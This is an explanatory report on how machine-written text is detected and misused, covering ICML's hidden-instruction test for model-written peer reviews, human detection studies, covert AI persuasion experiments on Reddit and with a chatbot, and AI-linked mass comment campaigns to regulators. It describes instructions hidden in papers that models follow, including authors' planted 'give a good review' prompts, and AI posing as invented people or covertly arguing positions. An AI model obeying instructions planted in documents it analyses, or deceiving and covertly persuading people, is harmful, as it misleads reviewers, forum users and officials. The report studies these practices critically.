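### Why a match is better evidence than a style score

A detector is more likely to flag someone whose natural style resembles a model's. In the hidden-instruction test, style does not affect the result, because the organisers create the randomness themselves. A reviewer who writes exactly like a chatbot still cannot know which two of 170,000 phrases belong to the paper she is reviewing. The guarantee also holds if people pick up vocabulary from machine text over time. Errors in one person's reviews may be related, which was a weakness of the NeurIPS scores, but the sum used here is valid whether or not the errors are independent.

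The guarantee covers only phrases that appear in a review by coincidence. The manual check was necessary because a reviewer might have found the instruction and quoted it, in which case her text would depend on the phrases and the guarantee would not apply.

A match shows that a model processed the conference's copy of the paper and that some of the model's output ended up in the review, which is a narrower finding than a style score aims for. It can't show who judged the paper, because a reviewer might have formed her own opinion and had the model polish her text with the paper attached. This distinction didn't matter under the ban, since any use was a violation, but it did under the permissive policy, where ICML took no action on matches. ICML said it was not judging the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

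### What ICML found

In March 2026 ICML announced that it had detected 795 reviews that broke the ban, about 1.5% of the reviews under it. They came from 506 reviewers, just under 5% of the total. ICML deleted these reviews. For the 51 reviewers who had used a model in more than half of their reviews, it also deleted the rest and removed those reviewers from the pool.

Authors had to nominate one of themselves as a "reciprocal reviewer" for each submission. Of the 506 people, 398 had this role, and ICML rejected the 497 papers they represented, about 2% of all submissions. Some of these papers already had a full set of reviews. In an update eight days later, the organisers thanked reviewers who had written to acknowledge the violation. These admissions give some independent support for the test's accuracy, but the organisers did not say how many reviewers had written.

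These numbers are a minimum. ICML expected to catch only "some of the most egregious and careless" use, mainly by people who gave a model the PDF and pasted its answer into the review form. In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80%, but not all, of the time. A reviewer who asked a model to explain a proof and then wrote the review herself would normally not be detected.

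Kim and colleagues also surveyed reviewers anonymously in July 2026, excluding those whom ICML had caught, and ran Pangram on a sample of reviews. The Pangram figures below come from reviewers whom the organisers had randomly assigned to one of the two policies.

| Measure | Ban | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing both hidden phrases | about 1.5% | about 2.9% |
| Surveyed reviewers who said they had used a model | 22.5% | 91.5% |
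| Reviews that Pangram did not classify as human-written | 51.8% | 64.6% |

The permissive column shows why the test cannot measure total use. Nearly everyone who answered the survey had used a model, mostly in permitted ways, but fewer than 3% of the reviews contained the phrases. To estimate total use from the matches, the organisers would need to know what share of model users submit reviews containing the phrases, which depends on how reviewers use the model.

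If the survey were representative, about a quarter of the reviewers under the ban would have used a model, and the test would have caught fewer than one in five of them. But only 1,486 of almost 20,000 reviewers and area chairs answered, and the conference's top-rated reviewers were overrepresented. Adjusting for those ratings barely changes the result, and people may be reluctant to admit a violation even anonymously. The Pangram figure suggests even wider use, but it includes reviews labelled "Mixed", some of which may come from grammar checkers, which the ban allowed.

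### Punishing co-authors

The rejections also affected people who had done nothing wrong. A doctoral student could have her paper rejected because a co-author had pasted in a chatbot's review of somebody else's work. She could not have checked that review, because reviewers must keep the papers they review confidential.

The organisers had published the rule beforehand. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* warns that if a reviewer breaks the policy on language models, the conference may reject every submission that lists the reviewer as an author. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues present reviewing as something authors owe in return for having their own papers reviewed. ICML seems to have applied a milder penalty than the rule allowed, since it describes rejecting only the papers for which the offender was the nominated reviewer.

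Advance notice made the penalty predictable, but it gave co-authors no control over the reviewer's behaviour. Deterrence is a better argument for the penalty. The threat of losing a paper, and having to explain this to colleagues, is much more likely to deter a careless reviewer than the threat of having a review deleted. Some survey respondents proposed the same penalty for low-quality or clearly machine-written reviews. A penalty that falls on whole groups needs very reliable evidence, and a style score that mislabels a few per cent of polished reviews would not have been good enough.

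### Deceiving reviewers

NeurIPS adopted hidden instructions for its 2026 meeting after Shah shared the method with its organisers. Its reviewers may use chatbots for background research but may not upload the papers. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports the complaints that followed. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, wrote that a trap "that presumes bad faith" damages the relationship that reviewing depends on. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, called the instructions a "poor mechanism" that puts too much blame on reviewers and does not address the larger problems of peer review.

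Shah replied that he had "hardly seen such strong support for anything" in his years working on peer review, because people were tired of pasted-in reviews. He ran the programme, so he is not a neutral judge of its popularity, but several respondents to the ICML survey also praised it. The charge of deception against ICML is weaker than it first appears, because Agarwal and colleagues had announced in December 2025 that the conference would use automated tools to look for violations, and the hidden instructions were public knowledge for almost the whole review period.

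Reviewers may also blame authors for hidden text that the conference added. Auer found a hidden instruction in the first NeurIPS paper he reviewed, assumed that the authors had planted it and initially rejected the paper. He changed his mind only after finding another in a second paper and reading about the matter online. NeurIPS says it has told reviewers who reported the instructions not to penalise the papers, but that does not help authors whose reviewers said nothing. A general notice that the conference adds hidden text would protect them, but it would also warn the reviewers the test is meant to catch.

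It is also unclear whether the NeurIPS test has the same guarantee as ICML's. One of its phrases was "This work addresses the central challenge", which a person could easily write. Atito found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed. If every paper carried the same phrases, a reviewer who naturally writes that way would match them in every review, and the proof by Rao and colleagues would not apply. NeurIPS declined to discuss the details, saying this would make the test less effective.

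### A method that weakens with use

Some ICML survey respondents called the test "already obsolete" because both reviewers and newer models could get around it. ICML had conceded that the test was not difficult to circumvent, particularly once people knew about it. Publicity reduces the number of violators the test catches, but it does not make a match less reliable, since the chance of a coincidence stays the same. A conference can therefore keep acting on matches, but it should not take fewer matches as a sign that reviewers have stopped using models.

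Authors also exploit the weakness that the test relies on. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes a preprint in which Nick Brown, a researcher who looks for misconduct in published work, found a hidden instruction for any model to write "a balanced but ultimately good review". The journal version did not contain it. Retraction Watch also reports that a paper in a biomedical engineering journal contained a hidden prompt meant to win a positive review, and that the publisher has retracted the paper. ICML forbids authors to plant such instructions. If a paper contains one, ICML may reject all submissions by everyone on that paper, whether or not they knew about it.

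ICML's instruction requested two phrases and had no bearing on the verdict, so the practices are not morally equivalent. But both work because a model may follow instructions in a document it was only given to analyze. If developers fix this, authors will no longer be able to manipulate machine-written reviews, and conferences will lose their test. Until then, the test also affects reviewers who follow the rules. Shah's team put instructions into all submissions, including those whose reviewers were allowed to show the paper to a model, and some of these reviewers ended up with planted phrases in their reviews.

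### Whether the ban changed the reviews

ICML also used its two policies for an experiment. The organisers randomly selected 1,686 of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted the permissive policy and moved them to the ban. They accepted 27.0% of the papers they moved and 26.5% of the others, a difference well within what chance could produce. The average scores were 3.31 and 3.32, respectively, on a six-point scale. Reviews of the papers left under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly better.

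A second comparison covered 940 papers, each with reviews from people the organisers had randomly assigned to different policies. The average scores differed by 0.002 points (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071).

These results measure the effect of the policies, which many reviewers ignored. Besides the 22.5% who admitted breaking the ban, 36.5% of respondents under the permissive policy reported a use that it explicitly prohibited, such as asking the model for criticisms. Kim and colleagues argue that this cannot fully explain the lack of an effect, because the ban did change behaviour. In the Pangram sample, it raised the share of human-written reviews from 35% to 48%. But if only 13 reviews in 100 changed, any effect on their scores would be diluted about eightfold in the average. A model could have shifted those scores by up to half a point in either direction without the experiment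 detecting it. The experiment shows that the choice between these two policies hardly affected which papers got in, but not what would happen if reviewers obeyed a ban or if they all let a model judge the papers for them.

Survey respondents repeatedly suggested that conferences provide their own model so that organisers could see how reviewers use it. NeurIPS is testing something similar with reviewers who volunteer. For each paper, it randomly assigns them to review without help, to use a model built into the reviewing website as they like, or to use that model with more structured guidance.

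## Whether human readers can tell: tests with officials, legislators and forum users

ICML could hide instructions in its papers because it sent every reviewer a file. A legislator's office usually sends nothing out before a letter arrives, so its main check is a staff member reading the letter. Before ChatGPT was released, researchers were already testing how well human readers could tell whether a text was machine-written.

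### Medicaid comments and letters to legislators

In October 2019, the US agency that oversees Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, was collecting comments on Idaho's plan to add work requirements. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, Max Weiss describes submitting comments written by a language model. He further trained the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 on 18,896 comments about similar plans in other states and used it to generate 179,034 new ones. He read 2,082 of these and kept 1,001 that were coherent and relevant. Over four days, a program entered them on the agency's website, where they made up 55% of the 1,810 comments received. After the consultation closed, Weiss told the agency which comments were his and withdrew them.

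He tested crowd workers rather than the agency's staff. To qualify, they had to classify at least five of six easy examples correctly, and 108 of 198 did. Each then judged 20 comments, drawn from 50 of his and 50 that other people had submitted, all under 500 characters. They were right 49.6% of the time, no better than guessing. They judged 69% of the machine-written comments to be human, and 67% of the human ones. They often thought human comments with typing errors or too many capital letters were machine-written. None of them recognised a machine-written comment that began "As a physician and health educator".

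Weiss had already discarded about half of the output he read, and the workers spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each comment, so the result applies to hand-picked comments and hurried readers. But staff with thousands of comments to process may also hurry, and output from current models needs far less selection.

In 2020, Cornell political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran an experiment on state legislators, which they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, such as gun control and taxes. The researchers gave these to GPT-3 as examples and had it write more. They then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 legislators, alternating between human and machine letters, and counted the replies.

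Legislators answered 17.3% of the human letters and 15.4% of the machine-written ones, according to Blackwood's *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (2023). The gap is small, though too large to be chance. If it arose only because offices recognised and ignored some machine letters, they ignored about one in nine of those they would otherwise have answered. Response rates were almost identical for letters on gun control and health. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, the rate for machine letters was lower by up to about four percentage points.

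A reply is only indirect evidence of what the reader believed. Offices may answer letters they have doubts about, and they left more than 80% of the human letters unanswered too. The experiment also varied only whether a person or a machine wrote the text. Students at one university had drafted the "human" letters, so an office that believed one came from a constituent was mistaken about the sender, even though a person had written it.

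Some legislators later explained how they spot fakes. One had noticed a letter from a "Rebecca Johnson" who called herself a single father. Others looked for local details, or represented districts so small that they could spot a fake from the name alone. Better models have largely stopped making mistakes like the single father one, and a sender can supply local details. Knowing the names in a district still helps because it checks the sender, but Kreps and Kriner expected this to be much harder for members of the national Congress.

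### Readers who use chatbots to write

These readers had little or no experience of machine-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested whether experience helps. They collected 150 articles of under 1,000 words from American newspapers and magazines, and had models from OpenAI and Anthropic write a counterpart to each from its title and subtitle. Readers judged the articles in five batches of 60 and explained each verdict. In some batches, the researchers altered the machine-written articles to make them harder to recognise.

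Four readers who did not use language models for writing judged the first batch. They flagged 57% of the machine-written articles but also about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. They still rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. A fifth reader, who edited machine-written text every day, was almost always right. The researchers then recruited four more people with a similar background, who all did well on the same batch. These five experts went on to judge all 300 articles.

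| Reader | Machine articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged | Lowest catch rate in any batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 96.7% | 6.7% | 90.0% |
| Expert 2 | 88.0% | 12.0% | 80.0% |
| Expert 3 | 59.3% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Expert 4 | 97.3% | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Expert 5 | 93.3% | 1.3% | 93.3% |
| Majority of the five | 99.3% | 0% | 96.7% |

The majority vote misclassified one of the 300 articles, and of the detectors the researchers tried, only Pangram did as well. Voting helps because the majority is wrong only if at least three of the five readers make the same mistake about the same article. If each reader wrongly flags 6% of human articles and their errors are independent, a majority will flag only 0.2%. The experts' errors seem to have been nearly independent, since independent errors at their individual rates in each batch would produce one or two wrong majority verdicts overall,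 close to the one observed. The majority flagged none of the 150 human articles, but its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 2%.

One reason for this independence is that the experts relied on different clues. They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, usually words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". They mentioned sentence structure in 36%, for example lists that always have three items, or the pattern "not only ... but also". They also noticed flawless grammar, a lack of surprises or humour, and quotations in which every speaker sounds like the article. Only Expert 1 paid attention to names, although at least 63% of the articles by each of two models included someone named Emily or Sarah.

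The inexperienced readers often looked at the right kinds of features but drew the wrong conclusions from them. They treated any unusual word as a sign of a machine, whereas the experts knew which particular words models tend to use. They also expected people to write more correctly than models, when the opposite is true. Weiss's crowd workers similarly mistook typing errors for signs of a bot, which was more reasonable in 2019 because GPT-2 often wrote badly.

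Nobody told the experts which of their verdicts were right, so they must have learned the skill beforehand. Using a chatbot is a good way to learn it, because the user knows that the text is machine-written. An assistant who opens a legislator's mail may read far more machine-written text, but seldom finds out which letters a machine wrote.

The skill can also become outdated. Expert 2, who relied heavily on vocabulary and had never used Anthropic's Claude, caught only 80% of Claude's articles and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in that batch. Expert 3 took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, which worked until the researchers switched to OpenAI's o1-pro, a model that uses both. Expert 3 then caught 17% of the machine articles in one batch and none in the next.

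In a larger test, *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people and found that they could not reliably tell which texts a model had written. This was true of all six models, including small ones that anyone can download. The finding seems to contradict the results above, but the study collected about two judgments per person, too few to identify individuals as skilled as Russell's experts. People who described themselves as experts in the field were more often right (a correlation of 0.35), while political orientation made no clear difference.

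An institution could therefore assemble a panel of practised readers, but mainly for a few important documents. Russell and colleagues paid each reader two dollars per article, and at that rate five readers would cost $100,000 for 10,000 letters. The experts also might not do as well on letters. The articles in the study were professionally edited, and the researchers make no claims about other kinds of text, such as social media posts. A 60-word comment may contain no quotations, names or formulaic ending, which leaves a reader with few of the clues the experts used.

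### The covert experiment on Reddit

In the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, which has almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their mind, even partly, they award it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran accounts there that posted comments written by language models. The Decoder reports 1,783 comments, while the archive the moderators later released contains 1,532.

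The researchers described their method in an unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). For each post, models wrote 16 possible replies and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked it for harmful content, and the account posted it, usually after about 15 minutes. In one version of the experiment, a model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, so that the reply could be tailored to that person. The instructions for this step falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports.

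Many comments were also written in the voice of an invented person. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed the released archive in *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) and found that 43% of the comments claimed some identity or experience in the first person. The deception therefore went beyond authorship, because the comments also offered false personal testimony that nobody could vouch for.

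No member of the forum exposed the accounts. The researchers told the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators informed the members on 26 April. The draft states that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments, and presents this as confirmation that people find machine text hard to recognise. This is weaker evidence than a test in which readers have to judge whether a text is machine-written. The forum prohibited AI-generated comments, so members had little reason to look for them, and anyone who suspected a bot could have said nothing.

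The draft also reported that tailored comments earned a delta 18% of the time and untailored ones 17%, compared with 2.7% for human comments that replied directly to a post. Tailoring comments to the poster's likely age or politics thus added almost nothing. Comments from a model that had learned from earlier delta-winning comments earned a delta only 9% of the time, so imitating the forum's style did not help either.

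Several things make the comparison with people uncertain. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but left out 583 that were later deleted, and the draft does not say whether they did the same for the human baseline. They also compared the best of 16 attempts with every direct human reply, however careless. In the draft's stricter comparison, the tailored comments did better than 98% of experienced members, those who had already earned at least 30 deltas. But members of a debating forum have come to hear counterarguments, and a delta doesn't show whether the change of mind lasted. It is also impossible to tell how much of the effect came from the invented experiences, since a false story about surviving abuse might have persuaded people just as well if a person had written it.

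### Objections and the university's response

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it, and that telling people about the AI would have made the study unfeasible. In a reply that Willison quotes, the moderators objected that others had studied the risks of manipulation extensively without experimenting on people who had not consented. OpenAI, for example, had used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions to test how persuasive its models were.

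Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University was more concerned about the forum, which depends on members trusting that they are arguing with people. The researchers could not have prevented this harm by checking each comment for danger, because even harmless comments could damage that trust.

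The university first defended the project. Its ethics commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. After Reddit's chief lawyer announced formal legal demands, a university spokesperson told 404 Media that the commission had advised the researchers beforehand to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice was not binding. The university promised stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities before such experiments, and the researchers decided not to publish.

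The argument that disclosure would have ruined the study is only partly convincing. Telling a poster that a comment came from a model would have changed the experiment, but the Zurich team could have recruited volunteers who agreed in advance to some deception. Volunteers may behave differently from ordinary forum members, a problem the team wanted to avoid, but a later experiment reduced it by studying volunteers for three months.

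### What passing unnoticed achieves

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use it for everyday tasks. The participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive content. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers divided them at random. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others had an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

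| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to argue about basic income, which came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics partway through to create more openings. When the chatbot mentioned basic income, it typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even among people who received the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, and those with more openings were no more persuaded, so lack of exposure does not fully explain the small effect.

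The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, whereas a covert remark might have been weeks old. In a side experiment on attitudes to social media, about 60% of the initial effect remained after three weeks. If the 21 points faded at the same rate, about 13 would be left, still far more than 1. The study covered a single issue and used deliberately restrained instructions for the chatbot, so a company willing to push harder might achieve more. But even with these instructions, users were slightly more likely than the control group to call the chatbot biased, and less willing to keep using it.

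The Reddit accounts argued openly but hid that a machine was writing, whereas Velez and colleagues hid the chatbot's purpose from people who knew it was a machine. Neither experiment shows how hiding machine authorship affects an argument's persuasiveness, because neither gave the same text to some people with a label and to others without one. The open conversation does show that a model can persuade without concealment, since participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, rated it as clearly trying to persuade them, and still changed their minds.

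Failing to spot machine-written text matters more when the sender wants it to be counted. Assuming equal numbers of each kind of letter, the legislators in the 2020 experiment sent about 5,300 replies to emails that no constituent had written, and nearly half of those replies answered machine-written emails. The emails could take up an office's time or distort its picture of what voters cared about without changing anyone's mind. Weiss's comments could have had a similar effect in Idaho. Most of those that took a side opposed the plan, and if he hadn't withdrawn them, anyone counting the comments would have found more than twice as many as people had actually sent.

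## Twenty thousand emails to a Southern California air regulator

In 2025, an air regulator in Southern California received more than 20,000 emails from a mass comment campaign, an organised effort in which many people, or apparent people, send similar messages to a public body. Weiss told the Medicaid agency which comments were his, but nobody did the same for the air regulator, which still doesn't know how many of the people named in the emails had agreed to send one.

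The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff spent nearly two years preparing Rules 1111 and 1121, which were meant to move households from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric heat pumps. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that heat pumps were to make up 30% of heater sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, and that manufacturers would have paid $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold. Households could still have bought gas appliances. The agency estimated that the rules would save about 2,500 lives. In June 2025 its board voted 7 to 5 to reject the rules and send them back to a committee.

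An item on the board's agenda normally gets a handful of comments. In a February 2026 story, the Los Angeles Times used public records to trace the 20,000 emails to CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company that sells software for advocacy campaigns and has advertised it as "AI-powered". The story also ran in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. CiviClick's client was Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, who said in a sponsored magazine article that the platform "made the ultimate difference". In the same article, CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its database of advocates. If so, about one in 25 of them sent an email.

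The emails were sent through CiviClick, a platform that offers AI tools, but nobody outside the campaign knows whether a language model wrote any of them. CiviClick says its AI helps real people personalise their messages, according to a Fast Company article copied in QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026). The software asks a supporter how, for example, a tax rise would affect her budget, and turns her answers into an email. CiviClick also uses AI to predict who is likely to respond to a campaign. The Los Angeles Times noted in its first story that it was unclear how the campaign had used AI, and Clevinger has since denied that it used such tools. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, doubts the denial. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) states as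 fact that there were "more than 20,000 AI-generated comments".

It is also unclear who paid, a question Klink did not answer. He is a partner at the lobbying firm California Strategies, whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of the gas utility SoCalGas. This connection is a reason to ask whether Sempra paid, but it doesn't show that it did.

People at the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote. Klink and CiviClick also took credit for the result, though both had a commercial reason to do so. Two of the seven opponents would have had to vote the other way for the rules to pass, so even a small effect could have been decisive. But the board was under pressure from many sides:

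- SoCalGas had objected in its *Comments on Proposed Amendments to Rule 1111 and Rule 1121* (2024) that the rules would place significant burdens on consumers.
- Almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules, by Klink's count.
- Bill Essayli, a federal prosecutor appointed by President Trump, warned the board that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. A federal appeals court had already struck down the city of Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings.
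- About 250 people joined the board meeting, and many of them worried about the cost of new appliances and the strain on the power grid.

### What five replies can show

The agency's staff also had doubts about the emails. One email thanked the executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Several emails under different names came from the same CiviClick address, although this could also happen if a platform legitimately sends messages for its users. The agency's cybersecurity team contacted 172 of the named senders to ask whether they had sent or authorised a comment. Only five replied. Two confirmed their emails, and three said they knew nothing about them.

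Unless those three had forgotten, their emails were cases of false attribution, the submission of a text in the name of a real person who did not write or approve it. Three cases are enough to justify an investigation, but five replies are too few to show much about the other emails. Even if the five were a random sample, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of unauthorised emails would run from about 15% to 95%, or from 3,000 to 19,000 of the 20,000 emails.

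The five were probably not a random sample, because people chose whether to reply. Someone whose name is on an email she never sent has a good reason to answer, while a genuine sender may see no need. Suppose that 30% of the 172 emails, or about 52, were unauthorised. The agency would expect the three denials and two confirmations it received if 6% of the people whose names were misused replied but fewer than 2% of the 120 genuine senders did.

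The bias could also go the other way, because people who had never heard of the campaign might take the agency's question for spam, and invented senders could not answer. The same five replies would be likely if 90% of the emails were unauthorised and answers came from 2% of the people named in those emails and 12% of the genuine senders. Without any assumption about the 167 named senders who did not reply, the unauthorised share of this sample could be anywhere from 2% to 99%.

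The low response rate is not evidence of fraud either. About 3% of people answered the agency, not far below the 4% who responded to the campaign itself, according to CiviClick's figures.

Contacting more people in the same way would not solve the problem. The agency would need roughly 100 replies to estimate the share to within 10 percentage points, which would mean contacting about 3,300 people, and the replies could be just as biased. It would learn more by calling and writing repeatedly to a small random sample. If 80 out of 100 people answered and 40 of them denied sending anything, the unauthorised share of that sample would be between 40% and 60%, whatever the other 20 had done.

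A Sierra Club campaigner also contacted people on the list, and all four he reached said they had not sent the emails. This adds to the suspicion, but the Sierra Club wanted the rules, and the Fast Company article does not say how he chose whom to contact.

The agency said that it could not draw a definitive conclusion from so few replies. A coalition of Californian cities and counties overstated the result, writing that "many" of the people contacted had been unaware of the messages when the actual number was three. Its letter appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI and public participation.

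### Four explanations for an email

At least four explanations are possible for any one of the emails, and each would leave different evidence. Much of the public debate has treated the emails as either genuine or AI-generated.

| How the email came about | What the named person would say | What the platform's records should contain |
|---|---|---|
| A language model wrote it and a real sender approved it | She sent it | Her visit, her answers, the draft and her approval |
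| A real sender submitted a form letter that software varied | She sent it, but may not recognise the wording | Her visit, her approval and the template |
| Someone used a real person's name without consent | She knows nothing about it | Her contact details, but no sign that she approved anything |
| Someone invented the sender | Nobody can find her | A name that matches no resident at that address |

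The text of the emails is mainly useful for telling whether they were written by a language model or adapted from a form letter. Sentences that recur word for word in hundreds of emails probably come from a template. A detector might recognise a model's wording, though less reliably in short messages, but it can't show whether the sender agreed to the email.

Consent and authorship are separate questions for organisations too, because an organisation can adopt arguments it did not write. Several local governments did this when they sent the regulator letters with near-identical wording supplied by industry consultants, according to The Daily Climate's *Gas industry campaigns against California clean air rule*.

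CiviClick denies sending any email without consent. Klink says the agency explained the costs of the rules poorly, and that the campaign informed residents and made it easy for them to contact the board. If they are right, every email had a real sender who approved it, and the three people who denied this were mistaken. The platform's records could largely settle the matter, especially if they include the time and internet address of each approval. Because CiviClick keeps those records, an investigator would still need to check a sample of them with the people named.

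### North Carolina, the Bay Area and Washington State

Consent can also be ambiguous. In July 2025 the commissioners of Forsyth County, North Carolina, began receiving emails supporting the expansion of a gas pipeline owned by Williams, an energy company. *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline* (Soraghan, 2025) reports that one commissioner counted 1,000 to 1,500 near-identical messages, sent through CiviClick. Two commissioners, a Democrat and the board's Republican chair, wrote back to some of the people named as senders, who said they had not sent the emails.

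A company representative said residents had sent the messages themselves from a web page, where they could check the draft, and that some might have forgotten. But Mike Atchie, who handles community relations for Williams, told the commissioners that people had opted in "on a holistic basis of energy infrastructure". By his account, someone might have agreed to support natural gas in general and never seen the email about this pipeline. Clevinger called CiviClick "a conduit" and said a third company had used the platform on Williams's behalf. Williams suggested that CiviClick could supply each sender's contact details, but Clevinger did not respond when Soraghan asked about this. The commissioners voted unanimously for a resolution raising safety and environmental concerns about the project.

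In the San Francisco Bay Area, a business group called the Bay Area Council organised a coalition that used Speak4, another platform that advertises AI tools, to email the regional air regulator's board. The emails concerned air pollution rules, and the regulator was considering whether to phase out gas water heaters. In the San Francisco Chronicle's *‘This was forged’*, residents denied sending them. The newspaper confirmed at least ten such cases, according to the Sierra Club. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that at least 85 emails were sent this way and that local people did not write or send them. If the total was 85, the ten confirmed cases show that at least about 12% were unauthorised, but they don't prove that all of them were.

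Green also found that the oil company Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The Council did not say what the money was for. The disputed emails date from 2025, so the money was not necessarily payment for them. In spring 2026 the regulator's staff recommended delaying the water heater rule by a year.

The dispute in Washington State was over names on an online list. Before a legislative hearing, anyone can register support for a bill or opposition to it online, and The Spokesman-Review found no apparent check on the details people enter. In February 2026, 130,000 people appeared on the list for a House hearing on an income tax for millionaires, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *WA lawmakers review duplicate sign-ons on millionaires tax bill*. Nearly 200 people had complained about false entries. Senator Victoria Hunt, one of the bill's sponsors, was listed as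 an opponent, GeekWire reports. The committee's chair, April Berg, said there were potentially tens of thousands of fraudulent or duplicate entries in Washington House Democrats' *Finance Chair April Berg on Public Comment Manipulation on the Millionaire’s Tax* (2026).

Invest in Washington Now, a group that campaigns for progressive taxes, counted 37,824 opposing entries with duplicate names. Techdirt covered these entries under the headline *37,000 Fake AI Comments Mysteriously Oppose Washington State’s Effort* (2026). But a duplicate may come from a forger, from someone who registered twice or from two people with the same name. It is also not evidence of AI, since a simple program can fill in a form with a name and a position.

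*The Data Doesn't Support the Narrative*, a post on the blog Unmitigated Risk, disputes that fraud explains the opposition. Both sides had suspicious bursts of overnight entries. The post's author counted each name once, left out those that appeared only overnight, and found roughly 90,000 opponents and 9,100 supporters, a ratio of about ten to one. The data cannot show whether the people behind those names had registered.

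### Investigations and a new California law

Environmental and health groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate the South Coast emails in February 2026. In March, 22 state and local officials asked for an investigation that would also cover the Bay Area and sent their request to three more district attorneys. None of these prosecutors had opened a formal investigation of the South Coast case when Takemura reported on it that month, and none appears to have announced one since. Nastri told his board in March that the agency was considering a more "aggressive" check of the emails and a secure website for comments.

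The legislature acted faster, and on 30 September 2026 the governor signed the bill that the Assembly committee had analysed. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), prohibits anyone from knowingly using AI "to falsely represent that a natural person" contacted a government agency. The ban takes effect in January 2027 and covers stolen and invented names. People may still use AI for their own comments, as long as they don't send far more than an ordinary person would.

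However, the ban applies only when AI is used. If a campaigner copied names from a directory and sent the same human-written letter under each name, the ban would probably not apply, although the people named would be harmed just as much. Prosecutors would have to rely on older laws against fraud or identity theft. If Clevinger is right that the South Coast campaign used no AI, a similar campaign in 2027 would fall outside the ban even if it sent every email without the named person's consent.

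The law also lets agencies check for AI with the tools that a separate law requires large AI developers to provide. The committee's analysis describes these as tools for audio, images and video, so they would not help with emails. Other agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that may be AI-generated, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). Such a filter could discard an email that a resident wrote with a chatbot's help and let a forged form letter through.

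Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill. They argued that officials would have no clear criteria for deciding which comments came from people, and would have to question members of the public to find out. Oakland Privacy added that California's law on local public meetings lets people comment without giving their name or address, or under an alias.

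## US federal rulemaking: finding duplicates, measuring AI use and proposed rules

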